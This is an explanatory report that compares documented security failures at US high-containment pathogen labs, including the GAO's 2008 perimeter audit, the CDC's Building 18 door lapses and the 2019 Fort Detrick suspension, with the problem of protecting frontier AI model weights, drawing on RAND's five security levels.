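# What security failures at high-containment biology labs predict about protecting frontier AI model weights

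## What is being protected in a pathogen lab and in an AI company

High-containment laboratories are biology labs built for work on pathogens that can cause serious or fatal disease. Governments have regulated them for decades, partly because even a small stolen sample could do great harm. More recently, AI companies have had to protect model weights, the files produced by training an AI model. Anyone who copies these files can run the model without its developer. Security researchers treat the theft of a frontier model's weights as a national security issue as well as a commercial one, where a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time.

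Auditors, courts and inspectors have compiled a long record of security lapses at high-containment biology labs. Frontier AI companies are young and have a short record. Whether the labs' lapses help predict those at AI companies depends on what each kind of institution protects and how.

### The four biosafety levels

US labs sort their work into four biosafety levels (BSLs), which come from a joint manual by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health. *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, summarizes each level. At BSL-1, staff in lab coats and gloves work on an open bench with well-understood organisms that do not usually make healthy adults ill. BSL-2 is for moderate-risk agents that can cause disease through the mouth, lungs or skin, and staff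 use a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure, for any step that might splash or create a mist. BSL-3 is for agents that may travel through the air and can kill. Staff do all work in a cabinet and sometimes wear respirators. BSL-4 is for life-threatening agents that carry a high risk of airborne transmission and have no vaccine or treatment. The rooms are airtight, filters clean the exhaust air, and researchers may wear full-body suits. "High-containment" refers to the top two levels. By GAO's count, 19 countries and Taiwan have BSL-4 labs, and four more countries are planning or building them.

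Most of these measures are meant to keep an organism in. The field calls this biosafety, which means protecting workers and the public from accidental exposure or release. Biosecurity is protection against loss, theft, deliberate release and misuse. A lost vial may be a failure of both, but often only one has failed. A researcher who tears a glove and falls ill has suffered a biosafety failure even though nothing has left the building, while a colleague who walks out with a properly sealed tube has breached biosecurity without exposing anyone. Federal reporting duties also differ. A lab that discovers a theft or loss must notify law enforcement as well as its regulator, whereas it reports a release to the regulator.

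The two rankings also order some agents differently. Anthrax can be prevented with a vaccine and treated with antibiotics, so labs can handle the bacteria below BSL-4, yet the bacteria are among the agents under the tightest federal security rules. Labs handle Lassa fever virus at BSL-4, but it is not in that group. A high biosafety level therefore indicates how dangerous a spill would be, but it reveals little about how hard the pathogens would be to steal.

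### How the US select agent rules work

The Select Agent and Toxin Regulations, unlike the advisory biosafety manual, are binding and carry legal penalties. They implement a 2002 act on bioterrorism preparedness. The CDC and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, enforce them through the Federal Select Agent Program. The current text, *Select Agents and Toxins* in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online code of regulations), lists 44 agents and toxins that threaten human health, including Ebola virus and ricin.

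A lab must have a certificate of registration to hold anything on the list. The certificate covers one location, named agents and named activities, and lasts at most three years. Each lab appoints a Responsible Official, who must be on site. The official is responsible for compliance and ensures that every registered room is inspected once a year.

Individuals also need government clearance before they can have access to an agent, through a security risk assessment, a background check that the regulation assigns to the Attorney General and the FBI carries out. Anyone in a restricted category listed in federal criminal law is automatically refused. For other findings, such as reasonable suspicion of terrorism or of working for a foreign power, the regulator decides. Access legally includes holding an agent or having "the ability to gain possession" of it, so a cleaner alone beside an unlocked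 freezer of agents has access. Cleaners and repair staff without clearance need a continuous escort wherever they might reach an agent.

The lab then writes its own security plan, and CDC and APHIS's *Security Plan Guidance* (2017) describes how. A team of scientists, security staff and, ideally, local police works out who might want to steal or release the agent, where the site is vulnerable and what the consequences would be. The lab's leaders then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and document any risk they leave unmitigated. The rules are performance-based, so a lab may meet a requirement in a different way from the one the guidance suggests, and two labs with the same microbe can lawfully protect it quite differently. Every plan must still cover certain topics, including lost keys and passwords, changes to locks and permissions when staff change, and a drill at least once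 a year.

Inventory rules differ between toxins and living agents, and the difference matters for the comparison with AI. Toxins are chemicals and do not grow, so the lab must record the current amount, for example in milligrams. For living agents in long-term storage, the lab must record how many vials or tubes it acquired, the building, room and freezer where they are kept, and who took them out and put them back. This makes sense because microbes multiply, so a figure in milligrams would soon mean little. But someone could take a droplet from a tube, grow it elsewhere and return the tube without changing the count. The lab must fully audit its stored stock when a collection moves, when the scientist in charge of it arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss.

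Federal inspectors may arrive without notice and copy any relevant record. Labs must report a theft or loss immediately, even if they later find the material.

### The Tier 1 rules of 2012

For years the select agent list made no formal distinction between its most dangerous entries and the rest. In October 2011 regulators asked for public comment on ranking agents by their relative bioterrorism risk, and a year later they published the final rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (Federal Register, 2012). It took effect in stages, in December 2012 and April 2013. Tier 1, the highest-risk group, now holds 13 of the 44 entries, including anthrax, plague, smallpox and the Ebola, Marburg and Nipah viruses.

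Many of the extra Tier 1 requirements concern people. The FBI checks for disqualifying facts at one moment and may not check again for three years. A Tier 1 lab must also judge each person's suitability before granting access and keep judging it afterwards. It must have procedures for staff to report worrying incidents or conditions in themselves and their colleagues. These measures amount to a personnel reliability programme, though not under that name. Staff also receive a yearly briefing on insider threats, meaning people who misuse legitimate access.

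The physical requirements in the eCFR text are more specific than anything in the general rules:

- Three barriers must stand between an intruder and the agent, each adding delay, and the lab must monitor at least one of them in all conditions.
- Only cleared staff may pass the last barrier.
- An intrusion detection system must cover registered space whenever nobody is in it.
- Guards or police must be able to reach the first barrier within 15 minutes of an alarm. Otherwise the barriers must be strong enough to hold an intruder until they arrive.

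Smallpox has its own security rules, which require a fourth barrier, a perimeter fence, guards on site at all times and Top Secret clearance for anyone who works with the virus unescorted.

### What model weights are and where the copies sit

A neural network produces its output by combining its input with a very large collection of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the output is useful. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that a thief would target the weights over anything else the company owns because they contain the results of all the costly computing, data and research behind the model. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids the expense of developing the model but still has to pay to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about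 750 words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

A vial sits in one freezer, but a working model has to exist in several places at once. RAND distinguishes five environments that need protection:

- the computing clusters where training happens;
- the research environment, where staff adjust and study trained models;
- internal deployment, meaning the tools that the company's own employees use;
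- the servers that answer customers over the internet;
- installations where a separate organisation runs the model itself.

Many of these machines may belong to a cloud provider, so security also depends on another company's staff and buildings. Most people who use a model only need to send it questions, not read its weights, so a company can put a narrow interface between its staff and the files. But the chips must read the weights to run the model, so encryption in storage protects them only until then. Some processors can isolate the memory in use, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that this hardware was not built to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries. The agenda proposes a sealed device, not yet available off the shelf, that would store the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant boundary.

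An AI company may also have copies of the weights that its security team doesn't know about. RAND lists backups, checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) and duplicates that a researcher made for short-term use and forgot. It gives an example from outside AI, in which a thief stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had kept personal records of 17.5 million people.

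Size is the one physical property of weights that clearly favours the defender. RAND estimated that frontier models took up terabytes in 2024 and expected them to grow. A thief would need about four and a half hours to copy out a two-terabyte model over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the company capped outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, the same theft would take about six months. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether a company could impose such a cap, called an egress limit, without crippling legitimate use. The cap also wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a pocket-sized drive, which can hold two terabytes.

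Once a copy of a model's weights is out, nobody can recall it. *Beyond the binary*, a paper from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), says openly released models have "no undo button" because anyone can download, copy and redistribute the weights indefinitely and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The same is true of stolen weights that reach the public. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on Meta in 2023 and on the French company Mistral in 2024. Police who seize a stolen vial can hope they have all of the stolen material, but a seized hard drive may not hold the only copy of the weights. The original file also looks untouched after the theft, like a tube that has lost a droplet.

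### RAND's five security levels

To build its scale, RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five classes of attacker by their people, time and money. The researchers listed the ways of stealing weights, asked the experts how feasible each was for each class, and assigned countermeasures to match. Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number. The attacker figures below come from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which reproduces RAND's original definitions.

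| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Some of the controls RAND expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Approval by several people, copy-resistant interfaces, two independent security layers |
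| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND's security levels first address insiders at SL3. A company can meet every SL2 requirement and still have no defence designed against its own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. The select agent rules, by contrast, require every registered lab to clear its staff before they handle any select agents. RAND also defines SL5 more tentatively than the lower levels. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build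 one.

RAND's lists of controls are based on expert judgement and are not offered as a complete standard. Its experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply on SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a number in the low tens.

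Reviewers of company security nonetheless still use the scale. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to research secrets. They kept the five attacker classes and renamed the original levels, which apply to weights, WSL1 to WSL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) takes its name and starting point from the scale's highest level.

RAND lists 38 attack routes in nine categories. Fifteen routes, in four categories, are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a forgotten copy. Five are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers without access to the files. Three involve unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps, and three go through suppliers. A guard at a pathogen lab would recognise the remaining twelve. Seven are physical, from evading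 a door control to an armed break-in, and five work through people, by bribery, extortion or planting a job candidate. RAND stresses that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another.

The experts gave fairly similar answers about ordinary hacking, but their views varied widely on physical intrusion, suppliers and human intelligence, where attacks are rarer or less public. The labs have decades of documented cases, at least on physical access and trusted staff.

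### When a lab case counts as evidence

A security failure at a lab predicts something about protecting model weights only if the mechanism that failed also exists at an AI company. Labs and AI companies both have badges, cameras and alarming worst cases, so almost any lab scandal can be made to sound like a warning about AI, even when they don't share the mechanism that failed.

If a scientist's keycard still opens a lab door a month after the scientist has left the job, the lab has failed to update a list of authorised people that it maintains by hand. AI companies keep such lists for buildings, servers and cloud accounts, so the same failure could happen there. A blocked exhaust filter at a BSL-4 lab, however frightening, is not relevant to protecting model weights, because these filters only prevent airborne release.

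A weak perimeter fence is a harder case. It matters a great deal at a lab, because a thief has to reach the freezer. Data centres have fences too, and some attackers need physical access to the machines, but a remote attacker can steal weights over the network without passing the fence. A lab's weak fence is therefore relevant to the seven physical routes in RAND's list and hardly relevant to the other thirty-one.

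## The 2008 federal check of perimeter security at five BSL-4 labs

In 2008, GAO sent auditors to all five working BSL-4 labs in the United States to compare their perimeter security. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce had requested the check because its members feared a terrorist attack or a theft. GAO's *Biosafety Laboratories* (2008) reported that three labs had nearly every control the auditors looked for and two had almost none. GAO's explanation of this gap is more relevant to protecting model weights than the fences and gates are, because it concerns who writes the security rules.

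### The 15 controls and how GAO checked them

GAO based its list of 15 physical controls on its experience with security assessments and on commonly accepted principles. It had used the same survey tool in similar assessments. It treated the 15 controls as a baseline for any BSL-4 lab, though it acknowledged that some labs faced more risk than others.

The check ran from December 2007 to September 2008. Auditors read each lab's risk assessment and security plan, inspected the site and discussed their findings with the lab's security staff. They also interviewed the regulators and read the CDC's inspection reports. They stopped at the building entrances, so they did not assess security inside the labs, computer security or insider threats. They recorded whether a control existed but did not test whether it worked. They did not visit at night and relied on what the labs told them about outdoor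 lighting.

GAO wanted a perimeter to deter, detect, delay and deny intruders. A fence alone won't stop a determined intruder, so GAO also looked for alarms linked to cameras, and for one control room where officers could monitor both and direct the response. The table groups the controls by main purpose, based on GAO's stated reason for each, and lists what the two weakest labs had.

| Purpose | Controls | Present at Lab C | Present at Lab E |
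|---|---|---|---|
| Deter | Perimeter lighting; armed guards at public entrances; roving armed patrols | Lighting, patrols | Lighting |
| Delay | Outer boundary; vehicle barriers; buffer zone against bombs; loading docks outside the main building's footprint | None | Outer boundary, loading docks |
| Detect | Cameras on every building entrance; cameras monitored from a control room; intrusion alarms linked to cameras | None | None |
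| Deny | No exterior window giving access to the lab; visitor screening; vehicle screening; X-ray and metal-detector checks | No such window | Visitor screening |
| Respond | Command and control centre | None | None |

Lab B had all 15 controls. Lab A had 14, lacking only an intrusion alarm linked to its cameras. Lab D had 13, lacking armed guards at its entrances and vehicle screening, though it was building an inspection station for vehicles. Lab E had four and Lab C three. Neither had a control centre or any of the detection controls, which is more serious than the low totals suggest, because barriers only delay an intruder and the delay is no use if nobody knows the intruder is there.

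### What the auditors saw

At Lab B, armed guards and local police patrolled outside a fence strengthened with cable. Everyone entered the complex through one guarded gate, and more armed guards stood at the lab's own entrance. Lab A sent all trucks through a single gate with an X-ray scanner.

Lab C was in a city, in an area open to the public, with few barriers around it. While the auditors were there, a pedestrian walked into the building through an unguarded loading dock. GAO later explained that people had been using the dock as a short cut. The pedestrian entered the building that housed the lab but not the lab itself, and GAO did not examine the doors in between.

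Lab E's only barrier to vehicles was an arm that swung across the road. Its guards were unarmed, except for one supervisor on patrol. An outside company monitored the alarm remotely and could not see what had set it off, and nobody at the lab watched the cameras live. Lab E was also the only one of the five with an exterior window that GAO judged could give direct access to the lab. The window looked into the room where staff handled BSL-4 agents.

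GAO withheld the labs' names at the government's request, but the Associated Press named the two low scorers on the day the report came out. They were Georgia State University in Atlanta and the Southwest Foundation for Biomedical Research, a private institute in San Antonio, according to CIDRAP News' *GAO says tighter security needed at two BSL-4 labs* (2008). Katsnelson's *Pathogen labs lack security* lists the other three as the CDC's lab in Atlanta, the Army's lab at Fort Detrick and the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston. It also cites the Associated Press as reporting that the open loading dock was at Georgia State, which would make the San Antonio institute Lab E.

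### Why the perimeters differed

GAO attributed the gap to the select agent rules at the time, which left each lab to write its own security plan. The rules required no particular perimeter controls and did not specify who should do the risk assessment behind the plan, so a lab's own officials could do it. The CDC approved the plans of Labs C and E and registered both labs.

Labs A, B and D also had to meet stricter and more specific requirements from other federal agencies. Lab B was a military facility and had to follow the Defense Department's physical security rules. One lab ran armed patrols because the agency that owned it, not the CDC, required them.

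Five labs are too few to rule out other explanations, such as funding. Some security officials at the labs with weak perimeters told GAO that tight budgets had held back improvements. Federal ownership can't fully explain the difference, because three labs had strong perimeters and only two of the five were federal. If the Associated Press identified the labs correctly, the strong non-federal lab was the one in Galveston.

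The best evidence for GAO's explanation came from security officials at both weak labs, who told the auditors that their managers had little incentive to improve security because the labs already met the CDC's requirements.

### Does a count of controls measure risk?

The CDC replied through its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), in a letter that GAO printed with the report. It argued that the perimeters differed because the labs faced different risks, given their buildings, their locations, the agents they held, and how they stored and used them. The select agent rules also contained more than 20 security requirements, on matters such as locks, inventories and training, and GAO had not examined any of those inside the labs. A presidential order told agencies to set objectives where feasible and leave the methods to the people they regulate. The CDC added that it knew of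 no research supporting these 15 controls, and it asked GAO for references and any peer review. In its published response, GAO cited no study but pointed to its experience and called many of the controls common sense.

The CDC was right that the total is a crude measure. Outdoor lights count for as much as an alarm system. Some controls also depend on others. A lab without a control centre cannot monitor cameras from one, so it loses at least two points for lacking that room. Lab E got no credit for having unarmed guards.

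The labs also worked with different agents. Georgia State said that its BSL-4 researchers were studying B virus, which causes a mild infection in macaques but can kill people who don't get prompt treatment. Regulators took it off the select agent list in 2012, explaining in the Federal Register that the virus does not pass easily to humans, that few human infections are on record and that antiviral drugs exist. A lighter perimeter was defensible if B virus was the most dangerous agent in the building.

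That argument can justify a deliberately light perimeter, but it does little to justify a loading dock that the public used as a short cut, which looks more like an oversight than a calculated risk. GAO noted that HHS had not commented on the loading dock or the other specific weaknesses, or on whether the labs should fix them. In its letter, the CDC gave general reasons why labs might differ but did not explain lab by lab why Labs C and E needed so much less security than the others.

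### What the two labs fixed

Georgia State said within days that it had added many controls since GAO's visit, and that the lab had always had several layers of interior security. Kenneth Trevett, who ran the San Antonio institute, said it was studying its perimeter and that GAO wanted "some fairly significant things". John Dingell, the committee's chairman, asked the president to halt work on six more high-containment labs until the existing ones were secure.

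GAO inspected both sites again in early 2009 and reported the results in GAO's *Biosafety Laboratories* (2009). Lab C had changed a good deal:

- Guards screened visitors and gave them badges.
- A new control centre monitored cameras that covered every outside entrance.
- The loading dock had a vehicle gate and a pedestrian gate with a sign forbidding entry.
- A guard stood at the main entrance day and night, but unarmed, because the lab said armed guards would cost too much.

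Lab C also planned to link an intrusion alarm to its cameras by the autumn. This would give the lab eight of the 15 controls, with two more partly in place.

Lab E made fewer improvements. It put heavy concrete planters along the road, began building a barricade to keep unauthorised vehicles out of a nearby car park, and frosted the window. These changes brought its total to six controls. It still had no control centre and none of the detection controls. It had formed a committee to consider further measures and planned to apply for a grant for alarms and cameras.

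Lab E's head of research operations also disputed the 2008 findings. He told GAO that the window's lower edge was more than seven and a half feet above the ground, and that it had bulletproof glass, inside bars and an alarm. The designers had included it so that staff could tell day from night. GAO replied that the window had given "visual" access from a neighbouring roof and was still not blast-proof. Both are real weaknesses, but neither would let an intruder in, so the lab's argument about access was stronger. GAO's criticism of the vehicle barriers was better supported, because the lab had since extended them to close the gap the auditors had described.

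Both labs improved their perimeter security after outsiders inspected them and published the results. No new regulation required the improvements, and the labs chose which gaps to close.

### What the CDC did about GAO's recommendation

In 2008, GAO recommended that the CDC require specific perimeter controls at every BSL-4 lab. By May 2009, the CDC listed a task force, a series of workshops and an interagency working group, but had no detailed plan. The task force dated from late 2007, before GAO's recommendation. The working group refused GAO's request for its minutes. CDC inspectors told GAO that their training and experience had been mainly in safety. The CDC said it was hiring a security officer and would develop a plan once the groups had reported.

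GAO marked its recommendation "Closed – Implemented" based on the Tier 1 rules that regulators proposed in October 2011. It described the rules as minimum standards for a group of labs that included the BSL-4 labs.

That description was too generous, because Lassa is not the only BSL-4 virus outside Tier 1. Nipah virus, which labs study at BSL-4, joined Tier 1 only on 16 January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 SA Grams* (2024). Hendra and Machupo viruses, which also call for BSL-4 precautions, are not marked as Tier 1 in the program's *HHS USDA Select Agents and Toxins List* (2025). A BSL-4 lab that holds only such agents still has no fixed minimum for perimeter security.

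### What the rules require today

Labs still write their own security plans. As of August 2026, the eCFR's *§ 121.11 Security*, the Department of Agriculture's parallel version of the rule, required a plan based on a site-specific risk assessment. Every registered lab must keep the areas where it stores agents separate from the public parts of the building. Labs with Tier 1 agents must also meet the minimums for barriers, alarms and response.

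These minimums are much looser than GAO's list. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, a lock on a freezer can count as the last of the three barriers that Tier 1 requires, so a lab may comply without a fence. Only labs registered to hold smallpox, foot-and-mouth or rinderpest viruses must have surveillance cameras. Under the 2012 rule notice, unarmed guards also counted as a response force, although GAO had given Lab E no credit for having them.

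Regulators said in the same notice that labs with Tier 1 agents were "already meeting these requirements". If so, the rules mostly wrote existing practice into law, although they do prevent a lab from slipping below it.

A few viruses do have the kind of fixed list of security requirements that GAO wanted. A lab with foot-and-mouth or rinderpest virus, which infect livestock, must have four barriers (including a monitored perimeter fence or equivalent), cameras that staff watch around the clock, and an armed force on site that can respond within five minutes. Smallpox has a similar list. Lab owners can still add their own requirements, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) has a manual of security procedures for its high-containment labs.

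The general rules may still change. A proposal in the Federal Register (2024) included a section on Tier 1 security, but the final rule in December 2024 updated only the list of agents and left the other proposals for later. As of August 2026, the department had not amended its security section since 2018.

The mechanism that GAO identified applies to more than physical security. If sites write their own security plans and need only a regulator's approval, their managers have little reason to do more than approval requires. As a result, one BSL-4 lab can have three controls and another 15. B virus may explain part of Lab C's low score, but it does not explain an unguarded door. An AI company that writes its own security plan is in a similar position unless an owner, a customer or a government sets a minimum.

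## Unlocked and propped doors at the CDC and at Fort Detrick

GAO's auditors assessed security only as far as the building entrances, and the CDC objected that they had missed the locks, inventories and training inside. About a year later, a CDC safety manager emailed colleagues about interior doors that staff kept leaving unsecured. In 2019, CDC inspectors reported a propped door at an Army institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The unsecured doors at the CDC were mainly a security failure, while the propped door at Fort Detrick was mainly a safety failure.

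### The Building 18 emails

The CDC's Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratory (Building 18) in Atlanta cost $214 million and opened in 2005. Its high-containment block has BSL-3 labs, for microbes such as anthrax and the SARS virus, and an area for research animals. USA Today obtained internal emails about the block's doors and reported on them in June 2012. *Security Lapses Revealed at CDC Bio-Terror Laboratory* (East Idaho News, 2012) says that ABC News then confirmed the emails. Security Magazine quoted them at length.

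Some of the doors have an expansion section that staff open to bring in large equipment and are supposed to bolt shut afterward. In November 2009, Patrick Stockton, a safety and occupational health manager, told several officials that people were not refastening the bolts. If this continued, he wrote, the CDC would have to look at individual access rights for those doors.

Five months later, staff were still leaving the sections unlatched. On 29 April 2010, Stockton told more than a dozen officials that "an individual with no access and no escort" had turned up in the animal-holding area that day. He had asked the research and animal teams, and nobody there had let the man in. Stockton and the block's manager, Anthony Sanchez, then walked through the whole block and found two unsecured doors. Stockton accepted that this could occasionally happen by mistake, but he now called it "a common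 failure point".

Tom Skinner, a CDC spokesman, said in 2012 that the man was a CDC scientist and had been in an outer corridor of the BSL-3 suite. Skinner could not immediately say why. The emails don't establish how the man got in, and they record no tailgating (following an authorised person through a controlled door without using one's own credential). Perhaps he more likely came through an unsecured door, since everyone Stockton asked denied letting him in. But people don't always notice who follows them through a door, and those who do may not admit it.

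The CDC's security office investigated, and its safety office sent staff what Skinner called "numerous reminders". He knew of no door incident after April 2010. But Stockton's warning in November had not worked, and no one in the quoted emails proposed changing the doors, for example by fitting a bolt that re-engages on its own.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee opened an investigation in June 2012, mainly because of airflow problems in the same building. At the time, the CDC inspected its own labs. It signed an agreement that year for the Department of Agriculture to inspect them, and the department had made seven inspections by July 2014, according to CIDRAP's *Congress probes lapses at high-containment labs*. That month the committee questioned CDC director Thomas Frieden about a newer incident that might have exposed 84 of the agency's staff to live anthrax. Frieden said the CDC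 had addressed the specific problems found in 2012, including security, but had missed the broader patterns, according to Roll Call's *CDC Chief Pledges to Improve Safety After Biohazard Lapses* (2014).

### Were the CDC's layers independent?

Skinner's main defence was that the doors were "but one layer of multiple layers of security". He said the other measures, which he would not describe, made it "close to impossible" for anyone without approval to obtain the agents. This kind of argument is reasonable, and nobody reported that the man in the corridor had reached a freezer. But several layers give strong protection only if they fail for different reasons.

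Suppose an intruder must pass three layers of security, each of which is down 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three are down 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that one habit or one badge defeats two of them. Those two then count as a single layer, and the figure rises tenfold to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, even though the lab nominally still has three layers.

An intruder who works in the building can also wait for a day when all three layers are down. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one such day in a 250-day working year, assuming each day's failures are independent of other days'.

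| How the layers fail | All three down on a given day | At least one such day in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 22% |
| The second layer is down half the time that the first is | 0.5% | 71% |
| One habit or badge defeats two layers | 1% | 92% |
| One badge defeats all three | 10% | Almost 100% |

The 10% is an illustration, because nobody has published a failure rate for Building 18. Real failures also persist for a time, as the unlatched doors did, so the yearly figures are rough. Someone who knew that one door was open would face only the other two layers, and the chance of both failing is again 1%.

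The scientist in the corridor was a CDC employee and presumably had a badge for the site, so the outer layers of security that would stop a stranger did little to stop him. Protection against him depended on the number of layers between an ordinary employee and the agents.

Federal audits raise some doubt that the inner layers were independent. The inspector general of the CDC's parent department reported in 2010 that weaknesses at CDC labs could have compromised their ability to safeguard select agents. Security Magazine's *CDC Bioterror Labs Cited for Security Flaws* reports that CDC officials again replied that the labs had redundant layers. ASIS International's *Audits Revewal Security Flaws in CDC BioLabs* (2013) describes other audits that found unlocked security doors and access cards that the labs had not programmed to limit people to their own project areas. Such a card is the "one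 badge" in the calculation, because it opens doors that are supposed to be separate obstacles.

In the summer of 2014, Department of Agriculture inspectors found worse failures at the CDC. Staff had stored anthrax in refrigerators in an unrestricted hallway, and one refrigerator had its key in the lock, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. inspectors find further anthrax violations, mishandling*. Other samples were in an unlocked lab that was not approved to hold select agents. These findings show that the CDC could not assume its inner layers of security worked, though they don't prove that the freezers in Building 18 were open in April 2010. Skinner offered no evidence that anyone had tested those layers.

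The Tier 1 rules, which took effect after the Building 18 door incidents, specify only how many barriers a lab must have. RAND's scale for model weights calls for independent layers, which is more useful wording.

### The 2019 suspension at Fort Detrick

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) is the only Defense Department lab equipped for BSL-4 work. The FBI had blamed a USAMRIID scientist for the 2001 anthrax letters, but the 2019 suspension began with a plumbing problem and was unrelated to theft.

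In May 2018 the plant that sterilised the institute's waste with steam failed. The institute switched to treating its wastewater with chemicals, which "substantially increased the complexity" of working in the labs, according to a spokeswoman quoted in *The CDC shut down an Army lab* (Myers, 2019). Regulators had already suspended the institute's registration once, on 28 June 2018, and the institute was working under modified procedures by January 2019.

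The CDC released its inspection reports and emails with many passages blacked out. In March 2019 its inspectors saw a worker without a respirator step partly into a room several times while infected primates were there in open cages. The CDC recorded this as an occupational exposure to an airborne select agent. In June its inspectors returned for what they called a surprise inspection, but they had emailed the institute the evening before, and it reserved five parking spaces for them.

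The resulting report lists its findings from most to least serious:

- **Two breaches of containment**, on 1 and 11 July, after the inspectors had left. Only this finding carried the label "Immediate Action". The CDC ordered the institute to stop select agent work in the affected labs until it had investigated the causes.
- **A systematic failure to follow biosafety procedures**, graded serious. The propped door is the first example, and the CDC blacked out the text after it. Staff had deliberately propped open the door of an autoclave room (an autoclave sterilises waste with steam) while they removed large amounts of biohazardous waste from the animal lab next to it.
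- **Unsecured waste**, graded moderate. Staff had left contaminated protective clothing in open bags where people without clearance could reach it.
- **A missing toxin record**, also moderate. The institute had received and used a toxin without creating the required inventory record.
- **Cracks in lab ceilings and out-of-date signs**, graded low.

The propped door was therefore a serious violation, but the breaches prompted the order to stop work. Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020) would have given some readers a different impression, because it described the door, the inventories and the cracks but not the breaches.

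The CDC suspended the institute's registration on 18 July 2019. In November it let some work resume, but the CDC and Army leaders had to approve each set of studies. It restored the registration in full in a letter dated 27 March 2020. Select agent research stopped completely for about four months and ran under restrictions for another four. The U.S. Army (2020) said there had been no risk to employee health at any time, which is hard to reconcile with the exposure the CDC had recorded in March.

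### Lost air pressure and lost access control

BSL-3 labs keep their air pressure below that of the corridor, so that air flows in when someone opens the door. If the door stays open, the pressures even out and air can drift the other way. Workers at Fort Detrick held lab doors ajar while they took off protective clothing. When CDC inspectors tested the airflow with smoke, it escaped into the corridor when a door was open for only five to ten seconds. The smoke did not leave the wider containment suite, but people in the corridor were not wearing respirators.

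The CDC objected to the propped autoclave-room door for the same reason. It cited the door under the biosafety section of the rules and gave contaminated air as the danger, not unauthorised entry.

An open door can let contaminated air out, and it can let people through without a credential or a record. Either can happen without the other. A worker who stands in a doorway for ten seconds may let out contaminated air but can see anyone who tries to enter. A door that is closed but unbolted, as in Building 18, may hold back most of the air and still admit anyone who pushes it. In an earlier incident at Building 18, the airflow system sent potentially contaminated air into a clean corridor, and the CDC sealed a lab door with duct tape, which addressed only the air leak.

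The main access failure at Fort Detrick in the June report was that staff had moved contaminated material to where people without clearance could reach it. Working locks on every door would not have protected it. Of these failures, only the bags and the unlatched doors are relevant to model weights.

One item in the March report was closer to the problem of shared failures, although the CDC classed it only as a "general concern" that needed no response. The institute was using a system that its vendor no longer supported, and it did not plan to upgrade because it was moving to a new building. The inspectors warned that without updates the access control and intrusion detection systems might both fail, so one outdated product could have disabled two layers that a security plan would list separately.

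### Why people leave doors open

Nobody in either case seems to have wanted to weaken security. In Building 18, people left the extra section of a door unbolted after moving large equipment through it. Bolting it was an additional task with no immediate benefit to them, and the door may look shut even when the bolts are undone. Stockton's threat to review access rights depended on the CDC being able to identify who had left the bolts undone, which is difficult when many people use the same door.

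Workload was part of the cause at Fort Detrick. Staff were moving a lot of waste, and reopening a door for each load makes the job slower. The institute had also changed its rules on protective clothing several times in 12 months, and workers leaving some labs had to wash their hands repeatedly in different rooms. The CDC's inspectors blamed this for an increase in departures from procedure since earlier inspections, and they suggested standardising the rules to reduce confusion. That is more promising than another reminder because it removes some of the reason for taking shortcuts.

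People also hold doors out of courtesy. Asking a colleague for a badge is embarrassing, and the colleague is almost always entitled to enter. The man in Building 18 was a CDC scientist, so he may not have looked out of place. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports in *What's Important About Access Control Systems?* that 61% of its survey respondents had experienced tailgating and more than half had dealt with propped doors. Yet more than 70% reported only one to five serious access incidents a year. The survey shows that these habits are widespread, but not how often they occur at a given door or why.

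Guards may learn to ignore door alarms that sound too often. Many access systems sound an alarm when a door stays open beyond a set time. If guards hear it 200 times a month and 199 of those are deliveries or people carrying boxes, a guard who ignores every alarm will be right 99.5% of the time but will miss the one intruder. Propping a door open every day can therefore defeat both the lock and the alarm meant to back it up. This is a general explanation, since alarms are not among the causes given in the Building 18 emails or the Fort Detrick findings.

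## The 2001 anthrax letters and the trusted insider

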